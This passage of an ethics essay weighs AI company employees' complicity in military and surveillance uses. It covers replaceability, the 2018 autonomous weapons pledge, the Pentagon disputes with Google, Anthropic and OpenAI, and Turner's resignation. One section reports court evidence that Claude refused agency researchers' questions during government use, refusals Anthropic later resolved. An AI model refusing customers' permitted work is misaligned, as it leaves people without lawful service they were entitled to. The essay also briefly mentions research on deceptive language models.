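| Government sales engineer | 3: works with the officials | 3: gets the system running on their data | 1: needs their project to succeed | 9 |
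| Outside evaluator | 2: has read the reports | 0 or 1: a good result may reassure the buyer | 0 | 0 or 2 |
| Academic on a company grant | 1: seldom learns what the company does with her findings | 0 or 1: lends her name, and perhaps a useful method | 0 | 0 or 1 |

The scores are rough judgements, and Lepora and Goodin don't use this scale. The last column multiplies two scores because someone who knows nothing or contributes nothing isn't complicit. It is more useful for ranking people than for measuring their complicity, but the gap between the sales engineer and everyone else would remain under most changes to the numbers. An individual's actions can also make their score very different from the one in the table, as when a sales engineer gets names removed from the ministry's list.

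### Safety work that makes the sale possible

The safety researcher's low score depends on the assumption that the customer would have bought the model anyway. That isn't always true, because armies and police forces don't want a model that makes things up, and reducing these errors is a normal part of safety work.

In an invented example, a ministry wants to scan the messages of 1 million people to find 1,000 strike organisers. An AI model finds all of them, but it also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, which is about 50,000 people. Only one flagged person in 51 is an organiser. The police can't question that many people, so the ministry doesn't buy the model. Then a safety researcher reduces the rate of false flags to 0.5%. Now the model wrongly flags about 5,000 people, one flagged person in six is an organiser, and the ministry signs the contract. Because of her work, about 6,000 people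 whom the ministry would otherwise have left alone now risk arrest.

If the ministry would have used the worse model anyway, the same research spares about 45,000 people a visit from the police. So the same technical result can contribute seriously to repression or greatly reduce it. This is a problem for anyone who thinks safety work is harmless because of its subject, and for anyone who thinks a military customer taints it.

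The researcher usually can't know which case she is in, but she can look for signs. If a customer will buy only if the product meets a target for the error rate she works on, her contribution is close to essential and her responsibility is much closer to the sales engineer's. If she would be doing the same project for hospitals and nobody in government sales has asked about it, her low score is fair. Some safety work also reveals a danger without improving the product. For example, a test that reveals deception may give managers a reason to delay a sale, although fixing the deception would improve the product and raise the same problem again.

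### Outside researchers on company money

An academic with a company grant can closely resemble Miriam, depending on the grant's terms. Miriam's laboratory was developing technology likely to go into weapons. But a professor who studies deception in language models, chooses her own questions and publishes everything can explain her work without mentioning any customer. Even on Kutz's view, it is hard to say what wrongful project she has joined. On a causal view she contributes little, since critics and regulators can read her papers as easily as the company can.

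Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, are less forgiving of this defence. They cite Widder and colleagues' analysis of US Defense Department grant calls from 2007 to 2023. Some calls for "basic" research, which supposedly has no particular use in view, included criteria such as building long-term relationships with the department or training students for the defence workforce. Widder and colleagues concluded that the label gives scientists moral cover while they still serve a military agenda. Company grants could work in a similar way, though the analysis covers only military funding.

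Refusing such money can be difficult. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI-related spending rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between 2022 and 2023, and came to make up 95% of all federal AI-related funding. They suggest civilian government grants, foundations and professional societies as alternatives, but that advice comes too late for a doctoral student whose supervisor has already accepted the money.

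They also prefer not to speak of complicity, and borrow the scholar Michael Rothberg's term "implicated subject" for someone who benefits from or contributes to an unjust system without controlling it. They use it to draw attention to what each person could change, rather than to assign guilt. A tenured professor could change much more than a foreign student who might lose a visa. This is a humane and probably more effective way to talk to colleagues, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to accept a grant. Nearly everyone in AI research is implicated in this sense, and the person choosing needs to know how much worse one source of money is than another.

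### "Someone else would do it"

The effect of the sales engineer's refusal depends on how quickly she would be replaced and how effective her replacement would be. Suppose her system leads to 100 arrests a month, or 1,200 a year. If she refuses the job, the post stays empty for three months and then goes to someone 10% better at finding people, who causes 110 arrests a month for the remaining nine. That makes 990 arrests, so her refusal prevents 210. If the company can fill the post the same day, her refusal leads to 1,320 arrests, 120 more than if she had accepted.

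MacAskill's argument about replaceability relies on cases like the second one, and he is right that they matter. A person who cares about the dissidents should want to know which case is real. But these figures measure only the worker's counterfactual impact, not what she is responsible for if she takes the job and causes 1,200 arrests.

The Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* objects that the argument has no moral limit and could justify dealing drugs or dropping a nuclear bomb, as long as an equally able candidate is waiting. MacAskill excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as hit man or concentration camp guard. The post discusses two of his reasons, both about consequences: a morally sensitive person probably couldn't do such work, and doing it would spoil her chances of persuading others to be generous. The post replies that drug lords build schools and hand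 out toys, and probably think well of themselves. Some are also popular, so reputation doesn't reliably separate reprehensible jobs from merely controversial ones.

In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed a clearer boundary. Replaceability can't excuse a job that consists of gross rights violations, but it can matter for a job that does harm only indirectly, through a system that many people maintain. This seems roughly right. The safety researcher is on the permitted side, and a sales engineer who tunes a system to identify strike organisers is at the boundary or over it. The product engineer is harder to place.

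Courts have shown little sympathy for people on the wrong side of that boundary. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes the philosopher Peter Singer as saying that strict utilitarians would have to accept that "at least some of the guards at Auschwitz were not acting wrongly". It contrasts this with a German court's decision in 2015 to sentence a 94-year-old former bookkeeper at Auschwitz to four years in prison for facilitating mass murder, although the SS could easily have replaced him.

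Lepora and Goodin's factors explain both reactions. If someone else would have done the work, the helper's act was less essential, which lowers the score for contribution. The score doesn't fall to zero, because the act was still voluntary, knowing and close to the wrong. For Kutz, replaceability doesn't affect accountability at all. So replaceability is at most a partial excuse, as the case of the arms trader suggested.

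People who excuse their part in a harm by saying that another engineer would have done it also have to apply that reasoning to the good they do, since another researcher might well have made the same safety discovery. Someone who discounts the harm by 90% because they are replaceable, but doesn't discount the benefit at all, is biasing the calculation in their own favor.

A more ambitious version of the excuse is that a decent person in the job could do it badly on purpose. Replying to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alexander Turner's account of resigning as a research scientist there, one commenter proposed that companies sign military contracts and then quietly fail to deliver. The commenter compared this to wartime Bulgaria, which allied with Germany but let administrative delays save most of its Jews. Turner agreed that deliberate incompetence is often clever, but answered that Google's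 contract gives the company no veto and requires it to adapt its safeguards to the military's needs. He also doubted that anyone senior wanted to obstruct the contract. Another weakness of the idea is that outsiders can't tell a secret saboteur from an ordinary participant, and often the saboteur can't be sure of the difference either.

### One contribution among thousands

Thousands of people build a large language model, and most of them could stop work without any customer noticing. In the discussion of the Uehiro post, its author imagined ten hit men who each give the same victim a dose of poison too weak to kill, though the ten doses together are fatal. It would be absurd to let them all go free because no single dose would have killed the victim.

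The poisoners planned the murder together, though, while most engineers at an AI company didn't plan any repression. The example shows that a small contribution can be wrong, but not that every small contribution is as bad as the poisoners'. Their shared purpose accounts for much of the difference.

The claim to make no difference also gets probability wrong. Suppose a ministry will buy a model only when it passes a certain level of accuracy, and a thousand engineers each make an equal improvement. Most improvements change nothing, but one takes the model past that level and leads to the whole repression. An engineer who can't tell whose improvement it will be has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing all of it. If the repression leads to 1,000 arrests, the expected harm is one arrest per engineer, the same as an equal share.

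Even a correct estimate of a worker's share of the harm may be incomplete. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, points out that genocide seems to be a different wrong from the many murders that make it up, because one group is trying to destroy another. No single contributor is guilty of that collective wrong, so we can't work out how to blame anyone for it by dividing up the deaths. Lawson starts from Kutz's principle and argues for expanding it. Assigning a worker 10 deaths out of 100,000, as in the earlier example, is useful for comparing outcomes but isn't a full account of what she took part in.

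A chief executive can cancel a customer's contract and a junior engineer can't, which is a good reason to blame the executive far more for what the customer does. But the engineer does control whether to keep working at the company, and having no say over contracts does little to excuse that choice.

### What classified use hides

Ignorance is a better excuse than the other two, because knowledge is part of the definition of complicity. An engineer who had no way of knowing that the company's image software would guide missiles isn't complicit in the strikes. If she finds out two years later, her earlier work doesn't become blameworthy, but she chooses what to do next knowing how the software is used.

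Few people at AI companies are in that position now. Most know that the military is a customer but not what it does with the model. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that even Anthropic's chief executive doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

Kutz's engineer doesn't know which of his modules will go into land mines either. He has reason to believe that some will, and Kutz thinks that is enough for him to share responsibility. Lepora and Goodin's condition sounds stricter because it requires knowledge of the wrong. Read literally, it would let people avoid responsibility by not finding out. A sensible amendment would treat people as knowing whatever they could easily have learned but avoided learning.

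When nobody outside the government can learn the relevant facts, it seems fair to hold a worker responsible for the risk she knowingly took, but not for a particular strike she couldn't have foreseen. If she thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that the customer would use the model for unlawful killing, she has to justify taking that chance and can't claim afterwards that she had no idea.

How the ignorance came about matters too. Managers who agree to a contract that prevents them from checking how the customer uses the product have helped create their own ignorance, so it excuses them little. As Turner puts it, "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He had proposed contract terms with audits designed to respect military secrecy, so he doesn't accept that a supplier must see either everything or nothing. The product engineer who had no say in the contract and learned about it from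 a newspaper has a much better excuse, though it gets weaker each year she stays.

### The 2018 pledge

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced that more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*. Google DeepMind and its head, Demis Hassabis, both signed. The signers called for international laws against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. Until such laws exist, they promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons.

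In April 2026 Google accepted any-lawful-use terms from the Pentagon, meaning terms that let a government customer use an AI system for any purpose the law allows. Turner argues that this put the signers who worked there in a difficult position:

1. They promised not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.
2. The Pentagon wants such weapons. According to Turner, it asked for more money for them in 2026 than for the Marines.
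3. Google has given up the power to stop the Pentagon from using its models for them.
4. A signer who stays and improves those models is therefore supporting the weapons, or at least appears to be.

Turner thinks this leaves a signer with three honest options: explain publicly how staying fits the pledge, say openly that they no longer hold to it and why, or quit. He regards silence as dishonest. He also thinks it damages later pledges, because nobody has a reason to take them seriously if earlier signers did nothing when their employer crossed the line.

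Turner himself considers the obvious objection that failing to prohibit a use isn't the same as supporting it. This is often true in ordinary life. For example, a company that sells trucks to an army without a clause about war crimes doesn't support war crimes. Google's supporters can add that it still turns down some weapons work, since it dropped out of a bid for a military drone contract.

But the reply works best for a seller who has no reason to expect the use. It is weaker if the customer has said that it wants autonomous weapons and has insisted on terms that don't rule them out. By accepting such terms, the seller gives up the power to refuse, which makes the use easier. Mellema distinguishes between enabling a harm, facilitating it and condoning it. Google's managers may have made autonomous weapons easier to build without condoning them. Whether that amounts to "support" depends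 on how strictly one reads the word in the pledge, and reasonable signers could differ.

The fourth step also depends on the signer's job. Someone at Google DeepMind who works on weather forecasts contributes almost nothing to an autonomous weapon, while someone who leads work on the main language model may contribute a good deal. Turner's conclusion is too strong if it means that every signer must choose between a public statement and resignation, but it is much more persuasive about the leaders.

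A promise can also bind someone whose complicity is slight. Two researchers with identical jobs contribute equally to whatever the Pentagon does, but one who signed the pledge has also made a promise. She may have changed her mind for good reasons, such as a more dangerous world. Saying so would be honest but wouldn't by itself release her, because other people may have signed, or joined her company, partly because of her promise. If she thinks her safety work is important enough to justify breaking the pledge, she is making a version of the permission claim and needs to defend it as one. The least that Turner asks for is a public explanation, which is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, though an executive may not be free to discuss a classified contract.

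Hassabis has offered some explanation, saying that the company's principles had not changed. *Why I left Google DeepMind* points out that he had co-written the 2025 post that removed the ban on weapons from them. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and another signer, supported Anthropic in its court case against the Pentagon and stayed at Google after it signed its own deal, but later left. In an update of 5 August 2026, Turner wrote that Dean had honoured the pledge by leaving, but noted that no public information connected his departure to the Pentagon. If Dean left for some other reason, he still stopped contributing, but other signers did not learn whether he thought the pledge required him to leave.

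## Can employees stop harmful uses from inside an AI company?

Many people who stay at an AI company with troubling customers say they can do more good inside it than outside. The record from 2018 to 2026 partly supports them. Employees pushed Google out of a military project, and the company then kept rules against weapons work for more than six years. But nobody has shown that a customer gave up the use the employees objected to. A few executives made the most important decisions, sometimes under threat from the government.

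### Project Maven and Google's rules

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, and a few days later it published AI principles.

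The principles included two red lines, which Turner quotes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons mainly meant "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". That October it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required.

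The employees had a lot of leverage. They made up about one in 20 of the staff of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at a time when AI researchers were scarce. The contract was small, and the government didn't threaten to punish Google for leaving.

Other contractors took over Maven after Google left, and the US military now uses Palantir's Maven Smart System. It is unknown whether Google's exit delayed the work. The protest did affect the Pentagon's view of Google for years. *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes a March 2026 *New York Times* article, which reported that some officials were still reluctant to rely on a company that had pulled out in 2018.

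The two red lines lasted until 4 February 2025, when Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed them. He has since said that the fundamental principle was always that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replies that people commit to a principle in advance so they can't talk themselves out of it later. He is right that weighing each case separately is not a red line. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, speculated that the company feared the Trump administration would treat it badly, but said he had no inside information.

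Google's staff had won a policy that its executives could change whenever they liked. An employee who joined in 2019 because of the ban on weapons had no way to enforce it.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The employee group No Azure for Apartheid had been protesting the company's Israeli military contracts for more than a year. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that its technology was used to harm people in Gaza. It fired several protesters, including some who had held a sit-in inside the office of its president, Brad Smith.

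On 25 September Smith told staff that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report. Microsoft had therefore disabled some cloud storage and AI services for one unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its other work for the ministry continued.

The protesters may have kept attention on the issue, but the journalists gave Microsoft the evidence it needed to act, by showing that a customer was breaking its terms. Those terms already banned mass surveillance of civilians, but Microsoft doesn't normally look at what its customers store. It is unclear how much credit each group deserves. It is also unclear whether the surveillance stopped, because the *Guardian* reported that the unit had quickly moved its data elsewhere.

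An employee who learns of a forbidden use may achieve more by disclosing documents than by petitioning, though at greater legal risk. Disclosure is much harder when the customer's work is classified.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that prohibited use for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In January 2026 the Pentagon gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept terms allowing any lawful use. In late February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he threatened to cancel the contract, label the company a supply-chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude anyway.

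Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to bar its contractors from using Claude in their military work. He had at first claimed that contractors must stop using Claude altogether, in which case Anthropic would have lost many of its largest customers, but he backed down.

Anthropic sued over both designations, and the courts disagreed:

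- **California.** In August Judge Rita Lin struck down the first designation. She found it to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, and permanently blocked it.
- **Washington.** On 25 September the federal appeals court known as the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case defines the risk in terms of sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The appeals court therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. It also concluded that Hegseth acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its public statements about AI safety.

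The evidence in the Washington case suggests that Anthropic's limits had some effect. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. The court thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited.

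On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had appeared by early December.

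The executives who refused had more leverage than any employee, and it is unknown whether pressure from staff influenced them. Readers of Turner's essay disagreed about why they refused. One pointed to Anthropic's legal structure, which gives independent trustees the final say. Another thought that people with so much money at stake could have found a way around that structure.

Anthropic's refusal to accept any-lawful-use terms didn't stop the Pentagon from getting them. OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of the deadline. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, that had agreements on classified AI work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The military also kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC story relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply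 Chain Risk* (2026). In November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities".

Michael has also said that the Pentagon will never again rely on a single AI provider. If the Pentagon succeeds, the next company to refuse will have less leverage than Anthropic had.

Refusing didn't ruin Anthropic, which listed its shares in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. But it was risky because, as one of Turner's readers pointed out, nobody knew in March whether Amazon and Google would keep selling it computing power. The appeals court has since made refusal riskier for other companies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the same law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. An executive who wants to reject a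 red line can cite that ruling to employees.

Anthropic's two red lines also leave out many harmful uses. A ban on *domestic* mass surveillance would not protect the foreign union activists in Stephen Fowler's hypothetical example.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI claimed that its agreement protected the same red lines as Anthropic's. Neither company's full contract is public, but a partial comparison is possible because OpenAI has published excerpts and described some other terms, and the press has reported parts of Google's classified deal of April 2026.

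| Subject | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | The model "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable law | The model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance |
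| Safety filters | OpenAI says that it keeps control of them | Google must help to adjust them at the government's request |
| Power to stop a use | OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms | No right to control or veto lawful operational decisions |

Turner considers Google's terms weaker because "should not" isn't binding. He is probably right, especially since Google also agreed to adjust its filters. But OpenAI's firmer wording on weapons applies only where some other rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon writes many of those rules itself. A reader of Turner's essay complained that OpenAI had no red lines of its own and relied entirely on American law.

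Google's sentence on surveillance is also ambiguous, because the phrase about "appropriate human oversight and control" comes at the end, after both surveillance and weapons. If it qualifies both, the sentence might allow mass surveillance with a human supervisor.

OpenAI added its clause on surveillance a few days after the deal, following public criticism. The pressure had modest success, though the clause still depends on what the law allows and on whether anyone can find out about a breach.

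Google's managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only "API access", which normally means a customer sends requests to the supplier's computers. Turner guesses that Google instead installs its model on isolated military servers, where the company can't see the requests. If so, employees can't check whether the military respects the terms.

### Turner's campaign

Turner spent several months trying to prevent Google's deal. Some of his account is easy to confirm. The *New York Times* reported on his petition, the court brief is public, he has published a version of his proposal, and the press covered the later staff letter. He is the only source for his private dealings with executives and for what managers told him. He says in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that readers can't verify these parts and should weigh them accordingly.

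The campaign began over a different customer, the Department of Homeland Security. In January 2026 its officers shot and killed two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He decided that Google could do without 100 research engineers but not without Jeff Dean, who helped lead work on Gemini, Google's main family of models. Turner says Dean suggested writing to Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud. Turner wrote to them, and none replied.

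When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in late February, Turner urged colleagues in an internal channel to stand with the company. More than 125 reacted with a heart, and he contacted them privately about a petition. Within a day or two, about 250 people had signed it. They asked Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed the red lines on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone, but left that out of the petition to improve their chances. Turner now thinks they conceded too much before negotiations began.

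Turner also looked for allies outside Google. At a conference in Paris he asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to support Anthropic publicly. Russell told the audience that his organisation, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, would try to poll its members if there was time, but it never did. Turner recorded the public remarks, but he says he was given the reasons for the organisation's silence in private conversations. One was that it needed more time, and another was that Anthropic had already spoken for itself.

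The court brief had more effect. In March, AI researchers at competing companies signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. Eighteen of them worked at Google DeepMind, and Turner says he recruited eight, as well as Dean. The *New York Times* reported that the signatures added to the doubts of some Pentagon officials, who feared Google might back out again. This is the best evidence that the campaign affected anything, but Google signed with the Pentagon about six weeks later, so any delay was short.

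Turner then spent vacation days writing a 25-page framework for contracts with governments. It had two main standards:

1. Google's AI would not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement. Missile defence and similar systems would be exempt.
2. Google's AI would not turn bulk data into intelligence about individuals who weren't already under investigation, whatever their nationality.

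The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body to advise on contracts. Google Cloud would hold two seats, and the body could delay a deal by at most ten days. Executives could overrule it, but all AI employees would learn of this in a yearly report. If a government insisted on any-lawful-use terms, Google would ask for the legal memos behind each intended use and decline the uses that failed its standards. Turner says that a leading expert on military law called the framework "actually pretty good".

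Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and proposed that Dean lead the review body. Dean didn't take up the idea. On 1 April Turner messaged Hassabis, who asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework. According to Turner, they passed him to junior colleagues and never gave him an answer. Managers had meanwhile been telling him that Google would never sign such a deal.

In late April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified AI work. Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong line to draw. Roughly one in 300 Alphabet employees signed, a far smaller share than in 2018. The press reported the deal within days. Turner says he heard about it in a group chat at 11:45 p.m. and that Google never announced it internally. He left on 9 June without another job.

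His plan depended on one person because a company can break up a coalition. If ten senior people threaten to resign together, the company can offer several of them large bonuses to stay, and the rest then doubt that leaving will achieve anything. Someone as important as Dean doesn't need a coalition, but everything then depends on what that person is willing to do.

Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal. He guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, because such a threat would have won at least some binding terms. That inference is weak because Google faced antitrust cases and had many government contracts to lose, so Pichai might have signed even if Dean had threatened to go. Turner also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his framework. The most he could realistically have achieved was for Google to turn down the deal, leaving the Pentagon with its other suppliers.

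### The people who left

At least three others resigned from Google over its military work in 2026. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, announced in June that he was leaving. The title of Collins (2026) quotes his complaint, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left in early October. He told the BBC that Google seemed largely unable to see how the Pentagon used its models, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

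Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, also resigned later that month. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she stopped work the day after news of the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. Her reasons also included Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. In her farewell letter she wrote that she no longer expected the technology to do more good than harm.

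Liguori told the BBC that colleagues were afraid speaking up could damage their careers. Google responded that staff have safe channels for raising concerns and that it forbids retaliation, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Both statements could be true, since a person can fear losing a promotion even at a company that forbids retaliation.

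No public evidence shows that these resignations changed a contract. They did make details of the dispute public, which may influence people deciding whether to join.

Dean has left too. On 5 August 2026 he and three colleagues announced that they would start a company, Discovery Loop, and Google is investing in it, according to Bonk (2026) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*. Dean said that Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep them, but that they wanted the fun and freedom of a startup. Google's investment also suggests that they parted on good terms, so his exit is poor evidence of a protest, whatever he privately thought of the Pentagon deal.

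### The case for a seat at the table

When DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014, the agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology, according to Hassabis. He later tried to give DeepMind a separate legal structure with a partly independent board, and Pichai refused. Hassabis then decided to work more closely with Google's leaders. He explained why to his biographer, in passages that *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes:

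- People who draw firm lines years in advance will probably draw them in the wrong places.
- A governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis.
- Someone who is "at the table" when a safety issue comes up can help to decide it.
- Google's leaders will trust someone who has built up successes with them.

Hassabis has a point about boards, since OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and he was back within days. Hassabis also has a point about firm lines, because a rule from 2018 could easily forbid a harmless use of a language model that nobody had imagined at the time.

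Turner answers that an executive faces the same crisis as a board, but has company shares, friendships and a self-image that are all reasons to go along. He calls the Pentagon deal perhaps the clearest test Gemini will ever face, and Hassabis's position at Google led to no binding limit on it. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but thinks Google's terms were close to the worst he could have imagined.

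The best evidence for Hassabis's side is Google's withdrawal from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Google entered the contest in early 2026 and its proposal was among those selected, but it withdrew on 11 February. Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially blamed a lack of resources. Turner began to campaign against the Pentagon deal two weeks later, so he can't have caused the withdrawal. Nobody outside Google knows whether Hassabis had any part in the decision, or whether the review was the real reason for it.

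If the review did decide the matter, people inside Google can still stop some weapons work. But the reviewers knew what the drone-swarm contest was for. Under any-lawful-use terms, reviewers approve a contract once, without knowing what the Pentagon will do with the model, and may never get another chance to object.

Influence that depends on trust can also disappear when someone changes jobs. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily control of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. Koray Kavukçuoğlu now runs DeepMind's research and the development of Gemini. Hassabis may still influence Pichai, but an employee who stayed at DeepMind because Hassabis was in charge now has less reason to stay.

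### How much this record can show

The public record probably omits quiet successes. Suppose a company considers ten harmful contracts. Managers drop five early because they expect staff to object, sign the other five despite protests, and later cancel one of those. Outsiders see employees win one fight out of five, although actual or expected objections stopped six of the ten contracts. The drone-swarm withdrawal became public only because someone talked to Bloomberg.

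Employees can just as easily overestimate their influence. A manager's claim that things would have been worse without her can't be refuted, and she has a strong motive to believe it. People who stay to have influence could test whether they have it by writing down in advance which decision they hope to change, who will make it, and what they will do if they lose. Turner did roughly this. He knew which contract he wanted to stop and whom he had to persuade, so he could tell when he had failed.

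The companies also differ too much for one company's response to predict another's. Microsoft enforced an existing rule against a unit of a foreign military. In 2018 Google gave up a small contract without a threat of punishment, but by 2026 it had watched the government try to cut off a competitor. Anthropic's executives had made safety central to the company's identity, and they might have lost staff and self-respect if they had yielded. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since November, and nobody knows yet how that will affect its next refusal.

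An employee's position in the company matters at least as much. Dean could get a meeting with Pichai, while most safety researchers can sign a letter. A government sales engineer has little say over whether the company signs a contract, but may be able to limit how the customer uses the product. None of the public campaigns tested that kind of influence.

Influence over contracts is a separate benefit from safety research, though people who defend staying often treat them as one. In the earlier example, the research saves 80 lives in expectation if only people now alive count, and the customer's repression kills 100,000 people. If the researcher also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing that repression, her influence would save another 100 lives in expectation, more than the research does. But if a competitor would take over the contract nine times out of ten, her influence would save only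 10. Under the same assumption, someone with a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the decision would save a tenth of a life, and the case for staying would depend almost entirely on the research.

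## Is having to live with what you did a moral reason?

An employee who can't change a surveillance contract can still decide whether to work for the company that signed it. If she leaves and says she couldn't have lived with herself, she may be talking only about her own distress, which counts for little against a real chance of preventing extinction. But she may also mean that the work is wrong, which would be a reason for anyone in her place to refuse.

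### George and Jim

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented two cases about this question for his half of the book *Utilitarianism* (1973). In the other half, J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone's welfare.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, which rules out many jobs. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he is opposed to such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to a man of George's age with no scruples, who would probably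 push the research along faster. He is making the offer partly because this rival alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

Jim is on a botanical expedition when he wanders into the square of a small South American town. Soldiers have tied twenty people up against a wall. The captain explains that he picked them at random and is about to have them shot, to discourage further protests against the government. As a courtesy to a foreign guest, he offers to let Jim kill one of them. If Jim does it, the other nineteen go free. If he refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

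Williams thinks a utilitarian has to say that George should take the job and Jim should shoot, and has to find both answers obvious. He thinks the utilitarian is wrong about George and probably right about Jim, but he objects to the utilitarian's reasoning even in Jim's case. If only results matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams calls negative responsibility. He accepts that the dead captives' relatives could truthfully tell Jim that he could have prevented the killing. But Jim's refusal wouldn't make Pedro shoot anyone. A theory that treats Pedro as just a causal step between Jim's choice and the deaths ignores the fact that Pedro and the captain have plans of their own.

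### What Williams means by integrity

For Williams, people have integrity when they act from the convictions and projects that are most deeply their own, though in ordinary speech the word mostly means honesty. He calls these convictions and projects commitments, and they can be to a person, a cause or a career. George's opposition to chemical weapons is one example.

A utilitarian George would have to treat that opposition as one source of satisfaction among many, and drop it whenever doing so would increase total satisfaction. Here he would have to drop it because somebody else is enthusiastic about weapons. Williams thinks it absurd to ask a man to set aside what his life is about for a reason like that.

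George's reason for refusing is that he is against chemical weapons, and his feelings come from that. Williams rejects the version of this argument that rests on how bad George would feel. Once George treats his conviction as a source of future unhappiness, he has lost the argument, because one man's unhappiness weighs little against his children's welfare and a slower weapons programme.

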